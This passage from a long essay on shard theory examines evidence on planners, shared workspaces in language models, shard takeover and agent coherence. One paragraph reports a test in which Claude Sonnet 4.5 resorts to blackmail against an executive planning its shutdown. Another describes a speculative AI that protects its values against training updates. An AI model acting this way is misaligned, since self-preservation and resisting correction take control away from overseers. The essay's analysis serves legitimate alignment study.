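This challenges the idea that the planner follows one line of thought, but not the idea that it is shared. One process could write the whole debate, as a novelist writes an argument between characters. The voices also disagree about how to reach the right answer, not about what to want. While rewriting a sentence, for example, DeepSeek-R1 suggested a word in one line and rejected it in another because it wasn't a word. The same kind of event, a correct answer, reinforced both moves, so they would belong to a single shard by the theory's definition.

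Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for personas in a model's activations rather than in its text. They defined eight, including a planner, an explorer, a verifier and an "arbiter" that commits to an answer. To find a direction for each persona, they took the average activations under prompts that encouraged its behavior and subtracted the average under prompts that discouraged it. They measured how strongly the model's activations pointed in each direction as it worked through multiple-choice questions. The "interpreter", which restates the problem, was strongest at the start, and the arbiter was strongest at the end.

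The personas don't look like separate parts, though. The eight directions overlapped so much that they amounted to about two to four independent ones, depending on the model. They were also no better than random directions at predicting whether an answer would be right.

Pushing the models toward or away from particular personas in particular paragraphs changed their accuracy. It rose from 62.3% to 64.5% in one model and from 44.4% to 48.8% in another, with a smaller gain in a third, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in a fourth. This shows that a temporary tendency can improve or worsen a longer piece of reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues stress that they aren't claiming the models contain distinct agents or voices. The personas are styles of work, so the results provide little evidence about values.

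### A workspace inside the model

Pope and Turner deny that shards have their own mental workspaces. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides some evidence that language models have one workspace that many processes use. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain consists of many specialized processes that mostly run separately. In this theory, information becomes available for deliberate reasoning once it enters a common workspace that the other processes can read.

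To look for something similar in Claude models, the researchers measured which internal states make a model more likely to say a given word, either now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's state at layer $\ell$ and position *t* in the text, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This is the average effect, across a thousand texts, of a small change in that state on the model's final layer at the same or any later position *t′*. Combined with the model's vocabulary, it gives a direction for each word. A direction can be active even when the model never outputs the word. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, and replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

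In a larger set of such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also affected plans. After a line ending in "night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's state, but many circuits use them. For example, the same swap of France for China can change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over a wider range of such questions, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength.

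Much of what the model does bypasses the workspace. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then named a French author when asked for a writer in the passage's language, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. The researchers don't interpret this in terms of shards, but on that reading, reflex-like shards could act outside the workspace while planning depends on what is in it.

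Anthropic's researchers also tested whether concepts could affect reasoning from outside the workspace. They split the representation of an unspoken intermediate step into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they held the workspace fixed, the outside part's effect fell to 6%, so most of its influence had gone through the workspace.

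The workspace is also small. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the workspace at once. The model could hold two concepts there at the same time, but had difficulty with a multi-step calculation while also holding something else there. This resembles Byrnes's argument that a brain can't develop several plans at once. If planning needs the workspace, a juice-subagent and a friendship-subagent in such a model would have trouble planning at the same time.

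These results make private workspaces less likely but don't rule them out. The researchers didn't look for shards, and they say they haven't shown that the rest of the processing consists of separate modules. Their method finds only concepts that match single words or word fragments, so it could miss a private store with other contents. The split tests were also about facts, such as which country a question was about. To test the claim about shards, researchers would have to check whether the model's competing values depend on the same workspace.

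One of the paper's safety tests comes closer to this. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned of an executive's affair and then of the executive's plan to shut it down. As the model read the emails, "leverage", "survival" and "fictional" all became active in the workspace. The researchers then suppressed "fictional" and other words suggesting a test. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most runs the model still refused, often on ethical grounds. Thoughts favoring and discouraging blackmail were in the same workspace, and removing some of the discouraging ones changed the model's decision in some runs. But the removed thoughts were about whether the situation was real, so suppressing them may have changed the model's beliefs rather than the outcome of a contest between values.

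Written reasoning seems able to replace part of the workspace. When the researchers suppressed the most active directions across a wide range of layers, the model did much worse on math problems it had to answer directly. Suppression hurt performance far less when the model could write out the steps. If several tendencies depend on the same internal workspace, they may also depend on the same written plan, though a written plan doesn't have to compete for space with everything else in the workspace.

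### Training in a taste for safety

If training gives a model a new preference and its planner is shared, the preference should affect many kinds of plans, including kinds that weren't in the training. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models trained to have a preference, such as for immediate rewards, increasingly slanted their written reasoning toward it, even when instructed to prefer the opposite.

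Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested how far a trained preference spreads. They wanted models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources, because a cautious AI might accept a deal with humans rather than risk rebelling. They described the preference in plain language and with a formula for the value of an amount *x* in dollars:

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

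By this formula, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about as much as a certain $38, so the model should take a certain $40 instead. But it should turn down a certain $5 for a 75% chance of $600, which is worth about $138. A model that always picked the safe option would get the second choice wrong.

One copy of each model acted as a teacher, with the description in its prompt. Another copy learned to answer as the teacher would, without seeing the description, in 960 open-ended situations such as planning a budget or responding to an emergency. This training included no choices between two options with stated probabilities. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies directly on such choices.

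They then changed the form of the choice. In some tests, the choice was part of a larger task, or the model had to act through a software tool. In others, words such as "likely" replaced the probabilities, or the model had to divide a budget without a menu. In two Qwen models, the best character-trained copies matched the formula 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the menu-trained copies. In two Gemma models, the menu-trained copies did equally well or better.

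Some of the failures look like action biases. When menu-trained models had no menu to choose from, they often answered in the format they had practiced and put the whole budget on the gamble. The larger Gemma model with character training answered without calculating on gambles where the formula gives both options nearly equal value, and it was too cautious every time. If its preference had tracked outcomes, it should have switched to the gamble once the gamble became good enough.

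The wording of the description also mattered. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better in all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". These wordings were instructions to the teacher, and the study doesn't show what kind of computation formed in the student, so the result doesn't establish that a value outperformed a set of IF-THEN rules.

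The study doesn't show that caution reshapes a plan with many steps, because it tested a single choice, even when that choice was part of a larger task. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, so the effect wasn't limited to risk.

Anthropic's researchers have more direct evidence about where a trained trait acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted it, which they hadn't directly trained. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" were active in its workspace at the relevant moments, and suppressing them undid most of the improvement. The trait therefore seems to have worked largely by adding considerations to the common workspace. This is roughly what we would expect if shards share a planner, but we would also expect it if a shard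 could plan by itself and used the common workspace to do so.

*To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) describes a system that could help separate these possibilities. It simulates students with different habits over long sessions in learning software. One component plans a stretch of behavior, including when it should end, and another chooses the individual actions. For each type of student, the designers train two small sets of extra weights, one for the planner and one for the component that acts.

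We could therefore give the planner a careful student's weights and the other component a hasty student's. If the simulated student still checked its work at the right points throughout a long session, the trait would affect behavior mainly through the plan. If it made a careful plan and then rushed through every step, much of the trait would lie in the choice of actions. A single model trained to be careful in one context and hasty in another would resemble shards more closely. Researchers could then check whether the two habits used the same planning circuits.

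## Would planning shards take control from simpler ones?

A shard that plans could gain influence by controlling which situations the agent gets into. Suppose a health-shard foresees that the usual way home passes a candy store, where the candy-shard will activate, so it steers the person down another street. The candy-shard then fires less often, so reward strengthens it less often, and it eventually fades. Chan uses this example, along with one about a work-shard that steers someone away from video games, to explain the thesis that agentic shards will seize power. Foresight probably gives a shard an advantage, but avoiding a rival's triggers is a poor way to eliminate it.

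Chan illustrates the loss of influence with a toy model. If a simple shard and a planning shard have strengths $z_s$ and $z_p$, the agent follows the simple one with probability

$$p_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{e^{z_s} + e^{z_p}}$$

When the two shards are equally strong, each controls the action half the time. If reward then raises the planning shard's strength by 3 while the simple shard's strength stays the same, the simple shard controls the action only 5% of the time. If the rise is 5, it does so less than 1% of the time.

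The model makes it look too easy for a planning shard to take control, because it assumes the two shards compete in every situation. A health-shard that keeps someone out of candy stores gains its strength at home and in restaurants. If that strength doesn't carry over to candy stores, the candy-shard will still control what the person does when they go into one.

### Does an unused shard fade?

Udell's *Shard Theory* gives a similar explanation for why so few people take heroin, even though they know it would massively activate their reward circuitry. They predict that a drug-seeking shard would take over and that the life that followed would serve none of their other values, so they avoid that reinforcement. Udell's law student, who turns down a top school to avoid becoming more egotistic, is also avoiding future reinforcement.

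An established shard doesn't fade in either case. The heroin-shard never forms, and the egotistic shard only misses a chance to grow. Udell's drinker, who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar, is closer to the candy example and is a counterexample to fading. The drinker's other shards steer away from anything to do with alcohol, but the alcoholic shard takes over once a cue appears.

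We should expect this from policy-gradient learning, which changes the weights in response to situations the agent actually encounters. Someone who never enters the candy store gets neither reward nor disappointment there, so the habit of buying candy could survive unchanged. Going in and losing interest would weaken it more directly. Ruthenis describes a lollipop-shard that dies out because other shards overrule it too many times. This is more plausible than fading through avoidance, because each time the person resists a lollipop in plain view and something good follows, learning makes resisting more likely in that situation.

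Unused shards can fade for other reasons. Later learning may overwrite them, and Chan mentions regularization, a family of training techniques that tend to shrink weights the network doesn't need. If regularization shrank unused weights by 0.01% at each update, they would lose half their size in about 7,000 updates. The training method would then mostly determine how fast a rival disappears. If training has stopped, the rival won't fade at all, though the agent can still avoid its triggers.

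### What the steering requires

To steer around a rival shard, an agent has to know something about when that shard activates. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a speculative story about training an AI to value diamonds, suggests how an agent could learn this. Someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby might imagine walking past the bag and out of the house. If their world model doesn't include the bag's effect on them, it will wrongly predict that they leave without eating. An agent that keeps learning to predict its own future will correct such mistakes, and so come to represent what triggers its shards.

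Turner's AI eventually understands its training well enough to predict how further updates would change its values. It then takes precautions, such as limiting how strongly certain shards can activate and restoring an earlier version of itself if its values shift too far.

Simpler agents might protect their values without representing a rival shard. Peli Grietzer, who found the maze network's channel 55, gives an example in *peligrietzer's shortform*. A keen math student takes ketamine before an evening of study. The math goes terribly, but the student has a good time, so reward strengthens the decision to take ketamine. The student's world model also learns that ketamine ruins math, so the math-shard opposes taking it again. This requires the student to predict a bad evening of math, but not the growth of a ketamine-shard.

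The outcome depends on how quickly the ketamine-shard strengthens compared with how quickly the student learns to expect the math to go badly. Suppose each pleasant evening adds 1 point to the ketamine-shard, and the math-shard bids −6 once the student has learned this. If that takes one evening, the total is −5 and the student stops. If it takes seven, the total is +1 and the student continues. A drug that added 8 points the first time would outweigh the math-shard's bid after a single use. Turner describes cocaine in roughly these terms, as a reward so large that it creates an unusually strong shard, active in an unusually wide range of situations.

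The agent also has to be able to choose its situations. People can avoid candy stores, but they can't avoid hunger, other people or their own boredom. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's actions affect what it encounters next and therefore what it learns from. Udell points out that this isn't true of supervised learning. A network learning from a fixed set of examples can't skip the ones that would strengthen a rival shard. Udell speculates that people can also weaken a shard by trying not to think certain thoughts, but calls this idea underexplained.

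### Reflexes worth keeping

Planning shards would not take control from many simpler ones. Udell expects agentic shards to bypass smaller ones when their ends conflict, but some reflexes serve the ends of all the shards. For example, pulling a hand off a hot stove is quick and useful, so a health-shard has no reason to interfere.

Ruthenis argues similarly in a discussion under *Value Formation* that people rely on fast heuristics in a fight, and that an agent that replaced them with slow deliberation wouldn't live long. No other shard would want to remove good heuristics for escaping death. Even a "chips-are-tasty" shard might survive a health-shard's attempt to remove it, if the person has a stronger preference for enjoying things or dislikes erasing preferences for practical reasons.

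Planning may also depend on the simple shards. One reader wondered why a real agent wouldn't emerge and make the shards obsolete, and another replied that the agent is made of shards. On this view, the systems that plan, evaluate and act all contain shards, so a planner couldn't remove them without removing much of itself.

### When the planner does the steering

The steering doesn't require any shard to plan on its own. A commenter on Udell's overview noted that the law-school and heroin examples also fit a mind whose shards can't strategize individually but look ahead when they act together. Such a mind would avoid heroin because a future self with other goals would do less for its present ones, which is the usual reason for goal-directed systems to preserve their goals.

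Suppose the shards share a planner, and someone plans the walk home while still at work. The planner predicts where each street leads. The health-shard responds to any thought about health, while the candy-shard responds strongly only to candy in view, so the health-shard's bid settles the route. The rest of Chan's story can then happen as before. But the health-shard has gained influence because it was active when the planner chose and because it responds to distant results. A candy-shard with those two features would bid for the street with the store. So if shards share a planner, we should expect control to pass to those that are widely active and sensitive to outcomes, whether or not they can plan.

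The argument fails for pure action biases. A habit of turning left at the corner might happen to keep someone away from the candy store, but it would be just as strong if the store were on the left. Such habits can deprive one another of reinforcement, but only by accident. Which one prevails depends on how often and how strongly reward has reinforced each, and candy-seeking is reinforced often and strongly. A more sophisticated shard can also prevail this way. Turner's diamond-shard comes to dominate largely because a diamond is present at every reward, whether the AI has solved a maze or won a game of chess.

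A takeover by stealth would need more than a shared planner. Turner imagines Alice, an atheist dating a religious man called Rick. Her shards for pleasing Rick find that he would be happy if she converted. Her other values would oppose that plan, so the Rick-pleasing shards promote more acceptable reasons for going to church, such as that it would be interesting or show respect. Going to church brings rewards, a religion-shard grows, and she converts.

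A reader objected that if the Rick-shards can use predictions about where churchgoing leads, Alice's atheist values can too, since they all share the same world model. Turner's best guess was that some planning is unconscious and that not every shard has access to it. This is close to giving some shards private access to the world model, which he doubts even advanced shards have. Another reader offered an explanation of Alice's conversion in which no shard plans it. A Rick-shard might simply favor any thought that seems likely to win Rick's approval, and trigger a general habit of rationalizing that belongs to no particular shard.

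### Ruthenis's planner

Ruthenis expects a more complete takeover, in which a general problem-solving process makes the whole shard economy obsolete. According to *Value Formation*, training can't put this process in control at first because the shards contain skills that the world model doesn't record, so the shards use it as a tool. The process then works out when each shard activates and what it seems to be for, and adds the answers to the world model. Eventually it sets its own problems, treating the shards as evidence about what its objectives should be.

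For example, someone tenses up whenever the grass rustles behind them in a forest at night. They conclude that this reaction is there to prevent ambushes, and adopt avoiding ambushes as a goal. They can now choose a campsite away from noisy waterfalls, which the reflex alone would never have led them to do. They can also ignore the reflex when it fires in a forest that they know has no predators.

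Old shards may fade because a new one takes over their reinforcement. Ruthenis describes a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows and comes to see both as signs of status. He would now gladly swap them for yachts and champagne. As he pursues status, a status-shard receives the reinforcement that once went to the shards for cars and pillows, which may die out. If the same thing happened in an AI with frozen weights, the original heuristics would not change, and the new value would exist only as a conclusion in the AI's reasoning.

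Turner praised the model's detail but didn't see why the shards would lose control. He thought the problem-solving process probably came from heuristics that used planning machinery, so generalized shards would more naturally go on directing it. He asked why a shard that values humans would ever bid for a plan in which people die. Ruthenis answered that it wouldn't, but that in an advanced agent its bid would count for less than the planner's interpretation of what all the shards are for.

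Turner also doubted that the planner searches for whatever best achieves a specified result. If he wanted ice cream within three hours, such a search might produce a plan to spend all his money hiring friends to buy it from different shops. He expected the planner to be another collection of heuristics, which might recall some relevant facts, suggest five possibilities and have the shards rank them. Such a planner can't make the shards obsolete, because it depends on their evaluations at every step.

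The forest example fits Turner's view as well as Ruthenis's. A shard that opposes being attacked, once it responds to predictions, would bid for quiet campsites and stay inactive where there are no predators. The two views differ over whether the planner would act on its own theory of the shards' purpose when the shards bid against it. Ruthenis thinks training would favor this, since an agent that can work out what its habits were good for can replace them in an unfamiliar environment. Turner considers this kind of argument sketchy because it relies on what training would reward without showing how training would build it. I think Turner has the stronger argument, but only about mechanism, since neither of them had evidence from a trained network.

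Ruthenis does allow for limits, since some people distrust abstract arguments for the greater good and refuse to trade their particular rules for a general principle. When a reader expected planning processes to defend their own goals, Ruthenis replied that a process activated to escape certain death is occupied with the escape and has no reason to check whether the person's moral philosophy might one day make it unnecessary. The same point weakens Chan's thesis, since a shard can plan well for health without planning for its own survival.

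Chan, who was summarizing the shard theorists' views, was also ambivalent about whether planning shards would take control from simpler ones. Chan expects that, if shard theory is right, the average shard, weighted by influence, will become more agentic as the agent becomes more coherent. But this could happen because shards merge and reconcile, without any of them taking control from others.

### Evidence from people and machines

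Both sides draw their main evidence from people. Byrnes agrees that a sufficiently foresighted agent will tend to protect its current desires, but warns that it might also suppress some of them, as people do when they use everyday tricks to break bad habits. Another reader of Udell's overview says they would probably discard their desires for good food and revenge and keep a few large ambitions, which worries them. Replying to a similar worry, Turner says that a shard's only protection is its own success in fighting for its interests, but asks why people still have so many values if one shard usually eliminates the others. He accepts that people with more power over their own minds might keep only one part of their values, but he doesn't expect it.

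Grietzer proposed an experiment in which an artificial agent learns to jump high for reward, then meets items that raise or lower its jumping ability. Researchers later add green potions that make the agent jump less well but multiply its reward, so drinking them increases its total reward. Grietzer's weak hypothesis is that the agent will try the potions and then avoid them, because it already has a shard against anything that reduces its jumping ability. Grietzer had not yet run the experiment when someone asked about the results. Grietzer, Udell, Chan and Turner do not report any case of a trained agent protecting its existing dispositions by choosing what it trains on.

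Even a positive result would show only that an old shard can block a new one. To test whether avoidance makes an established shard fade, researchers could train agents to like the potions, then give them a reason to stay away. A second group would have the same initial training, but a wall would then keep them from the potions. If both groups went back to drinking when given a potion, avoidance would have left the old shard intact. If the habit had faded equally in both, ordinary forgetting would explain it, and planning would have mattered only because it kept the agents away.

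## How coherent would an agent made of shards be?

A coherent agent's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes across situations and times. The ranking can take circumstances into account, so wanting water only when thirsty is coherent, because drinking while thirsty is a different outcome from drinking while full. But if we counted every change in circumstances as making a new outcome, no behavior could be incoherent. The idea is useful only if we count just the differences that the agent has some reason to care about.

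### Reflexes, planners and bargainers

Action biases do nothing to resolve conflicts with one another. Suppose praise has taught a child to put a toy train on the shelf whenever it is on the floor, and the fun of playing has taught the same child to take it down whenever it is on the shelf. With only these two reflexes, the child would move the train up and down all afternoon. Neither reflex involves predicting the effects of the other, so neither can steer the child out of the cycle. The conflict lasts until further learning weakens one of them or a planner steps in, and learning can't help much with a conflict that rarely comes up. If one consistent reward has trained all the reflexes, however, they can produce choices as orderly as any planner's, at least in familiar situations.

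A shared planner is as coherent as the weights it gives the shards are stable. We can write its score for a plan *p* in context *c* as

$$S(p, c) = \sum_i w_i(c)\, U_i(p)$$

where $U_i(p)$ is how much shard *i* favors the plan's predicted result and $w_i(c)$ is how much that shard counts in this context. If the weights never change, the planner ranks everything by one function. Suppose instead that juice is worth 4 points to one shard, the train is worth 4 points to another, and a sticker is worth 1 point everywhere. In the kitchen the juice-shard has weight 1 and the train-shard ½, and in the playroom it is the other way round. In the kitchen, the child will give up the train and a sticker for some juice, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. In the playroom, the child will give up the juice and a sticker to get the train back. Each round trip costs two stickers and changes nothing else.

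Economists call such a series of trades a money pump. A planner that foresees how its weights will shift can avoid the loss by refusing the first trade, like the sophisticated chooser who stays out of the sweets aisle. This doesn't stop the weights from shifting.

Subagents could instead agree on fixed weights. According to Udell's *Shard Theory*, shards that negotiated perfectly would pursue something close to a single blended utility function, while poor negotiation would produce swings like the binge drinker's. Udell finds some hope in this because, if training gives an AI a few shards for human values, those shards could bargain on our behalf. Even a small weight in the blended function might be worth a great deal to us if the AI controlled enormous resources.

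Shards with a small weight may get nothing, though. Suppose our shards have a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.9. If each shard's utility is proportional to its resources, the blended function is highest when the others get everything. If each shard's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so that extra resources matter less and less, our shards get a tenth. Udell's hope depends on how the shards value extra resources as well as on how well they bargain.

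Turner expects many minds made of shards to settle into maximizing expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by probability. He imagines having one shard that cares about dogs and another that cares about diamonds. The dog-shard makes him daydream about dogs at work, so he does worse in life and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. Both shards would do better with a way of making decisions that avoided this, and Turner thinks they would adopt one, given time and enough ability to modify themselves.

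He calls this a somewhat mild claim. In his view, the agent makes a utility function to guide its own decisions, so the shards would reject any function they could foresee leading to outcomes they disliked, such as a universe filled with dog-like and diamond-like squiggles. They also wouldn't spend much effort on becoming consistent about situations they never expected to meet.

The person who had asked Turner about this was not fully reassured. They thought that the shards might not be smart enough to spot a bad utility function, that a function that suited an AI's shards might not suit humans, and that competition might push AIs to become optimizers before they were ready.

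Turner's example doesn't require subagents. A shared planner could predict that daydreaming leads to fewer dogs, and the dog-shard would only have to bid for the plan with more dogs. But the dog-shard must be active when the planner considers the change. An agent that reformed itself in a jewelry store, where that shard might be inactive, might become very coherent but care much less about dogs.

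### A committee with vetoes

Chan had John Wentworth's formal models in mind when contrasting shards with subagents. Wentworth argued in a 2019 post, *Why Subagents?*, that a group can lack a complete ranking of its options without being open to exploitation. Suppose a committee of two has a pizza and changes it only if neither member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushrooms. Both will accept a swap from plain cheese to either topping. But once they have one topping, the member who wants it will veto a swap to the other.

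The committee's preferences are incomplete. It doesn't prefer either topping, but it isn't indifferent either, because it keeps whichever one it has instead of swapping freely. Nobody can run a money pump on it, since its preferences contain no cycles.

Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any set of preferences that has no cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. This includes preferences that depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The committee can represent this if we treat "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as separate states that look the same from outside. Financial markets also have a hidden state, the distribution of wealth among traders, and Wentworth argues that this is why a market as a whole has no utility function. The strengths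 of an agent's shards would be another hidden state, because they depend on which rewards the agent received.

Wentworth would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would look more like several optimizers negotiating than a single one. The mathematics alone doesn't support that bet, because a clerk who follows the rule "never change the pizza once it has a topping" behaves just like the committee without containing several optimizers.

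The committee also isn't a very natural model of bidding shards. Bids add up, so a bid of 10 points beats a bid of −6, whereas a veto blocks a change however much the other members want it. A planner that adds up bids with fixed weights always has a complete ranking. Vetoes would matter if some shards could block a plan outright. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that people work roughly this way. On this view, some parts of a person can stop a particular decision, and if we ignore the parts that can't, those that can look like a committee that has to be unanimous.

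### Trading vetoes away

Four years later Wentworth had changed course. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee gain by signing contracts that complete its preferences. Their example is a pizza that the two of them have to share:

| Value to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
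| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Somebody occasionally offers John and David a random pizza in exchange for the one they have, and either can refuse. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function fits these choices. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, which contradicts their shared preference for pepperoni.

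Before any offers arrive, John could agree to allow the change to anchovy if David allows the change to pepperoni. For this to be fair, the two changes have to happen equally often. Suppose dropping both vetoes would move 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, but 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. David then agrees to roll dice when they sign the agreement and drop his veto with a probability of only one half. On average, anchovy is as likely as before, and 10 percentage points have moved from mushroom to pepperoni. John and David each gain 0.1 points.

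Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee will keep signing such contracts until it acts like a single utility maximizer, unless bargaining fails. They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and list several gaps. One is that the members ignore the future while trading but consider it when they sign. If they looked ahead throughout, they might want a mushroom pizza just to trade it for sausage, and the mushroom pizza's value would change as time ran out. The contract would then have to be a policy that adapts to new information. John and David must also agree on how likely the offers are, or there may be no probabilities that both find attractive.

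Shards could agree to give up a veto in return for a later benefit if they were subagents, but not if they were reflexes. Pope came to think that even subagents would usually need too much computation to work out what such deals were worth. A shared planner could get the same result without a contract by adding up the shards' bids with fixed weights.

### Does incompleteness cost anything?

People in AI safety have long made arguments like these, claiming that an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way that the agent cares about and worse in none. They conclude that very capable agents will maximize expected utility, since such agents would avoid dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems cited for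 this claim and found that none establishes it.

The most famous of these theorems is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. An agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. They must be complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). Mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is better. And no option may be so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. The theorem doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating these conditions.

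Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose the person has the egg with the dollar. They could swap it for the album, since they don't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg without the dollar, which would leave them a dollar poorer. Under Thornley's policy, they keep the album after the first swap, because the egg without the dollar is worse than the egg with the dollar, which they turned down. Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences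 if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backward from the later ones. The best-known money-pump arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps.

Some readers thought Thornley's definition of "coherence theorem" was too narrow, since people often use the phrase for any result that links avoiding some kind of waste to some kind of order. That is partly a dispute about words, and it matters more whether the policy answers Wentworth and Lorell, who published a few months later. Their pizza offers are random, so John and David don't know in advance which trades are coming, but Thornley's proof requires that they do. John and David's contract also prevents a different loss from the one the policy prevents. Without the contract, neither ends up with a pizza worse than one he turned down,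 but they miss a chance of a better one.

An agent with gaps in its preferences could also get that gain without completing them. It would randomly accept some swaps from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni, in the proportions the contract specifies. It has no preference about either swap, so it never acts against a preference. From outside, it would look as if it had completed its preferences, though it could stop following this rule for accepting swaps at any time.

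So competence alone doesn't have to turn an agent made of shards into a single maximizer. But following Thornley's policy takes some competence, because the agent has to remember what it turned down and compare that with what is on offer. A planner can do this, but a collection of action biases can't, unless training happened to produce a habit with the same effect.

### Fixed weights and shared beliefs

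If the shards do reach an efficient compromise, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi describes its form. A policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. In the version given by Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, two parties with the same beliefs have an efficient policy $\pi^*$ exactly when it maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities:

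$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 \,\right], \qquad w_1, w_2 \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what might happen under policy $\pi$, using the probabilities that both parties accept. The proof relies on being able to choose between policies at random. Suppose a juice-shard and a friendship-shard consider four plans, worth (8, 1), (1, 8), (5, 5) and (4, 4) to them respectively. Flipping a coin between the first two gives an average of (4.5, 4.5), so the fourth plan is inefficient. A plot of all the plans and their mixtures fills a shape with straight edges and no dents. Each efficient point is on the outer edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

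With equal weights, the third plan wins. If the juice-shard's weight rises to 0.7, the first plan wins by 5.9 points to 5. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, which could come from bargaining, from the shards' strengths when they made the deal, or from the planner's design. But once the weights are set, they have to stay fixed. This is the precise version of Udell's claim about perfect negotiation, and it depends on the shards having the same beliefs.

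### A bet on the rain

Private world models would change the result. Suppose two subagents want the same prize, which is worth 1 point to whichever gets it. The first thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9, and the second thinks it is 0.1. They agree that the first gets the prize if it rains and the second gets it if it stays dry. Each then expects 0.9 points. If they shared the same beliefs, their chances of getting the prize would have to add up to 1, so no deal could let both expect 0.9.

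Andrew Critch worked out the general rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) and, later that year, in the paper with Stuart Russell. An efficient policy judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It also shifts weight toward whichever party predicted the observations better. After an observation *o*, the new weight of party *i* is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\, P_i(o)}{w_1 P_1(o) + w_2 P_2(o)}$$

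where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that the party gave to *o* beforehand. If the subagents start with equal weights and it rains, the first now has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If they make the same forecasts for each of three days and it rains every time, the first ends up with 729 times the second's weight. The second subagent's interests then hardly count, even in decisions that have nothing to do with the weather.

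In the rain example, a planner with fixed, equal weights would be indifferent about who gets the prize, so it could match the deal by luck if it broke the tie according to the weather. Critch and Russell use an example without ties. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 points and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 27 points. With equal fixed weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, because 20 + 20 is more than 30, and they get 20 points each. With very unequal weights, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. No fixed weights give both of them an expected 27 points.

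The robot follows one policy, chosen in advance, that Alice and Bob both prefer to always cutting the cake in half. The policy gives the cake sometimes to Alice and sometimes to Bob, depending on a color that neither of them cares about, so someone watching the robot would probably call it incoherent. Critch and Russell show that such a policy is also the best one for a single agent who thinks a hidden coin has decided whether it lives in Alice's world, with her values, or in Bob's world, with his. So the robot is coherent if we judge its whole policy, but not if we look for one stable ranking of who gets the cake.

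The result assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change its own. This might be rare among shards in one brain, which see the same evidence. If shards share a world model, as Turner argues, they have no difference in beliefs to bet on. Sotala argues that separate stores of memory amount to separate world models. In that case shards could make such bets, but only if something held the loser to the deal, because once it has rained, the second subagent would do better to fight for the prize than to give it up. An agent whose shards kept betting and then refusing to honor the bets would waste effort as well as shifting its priorities.

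### How consistent are language models?

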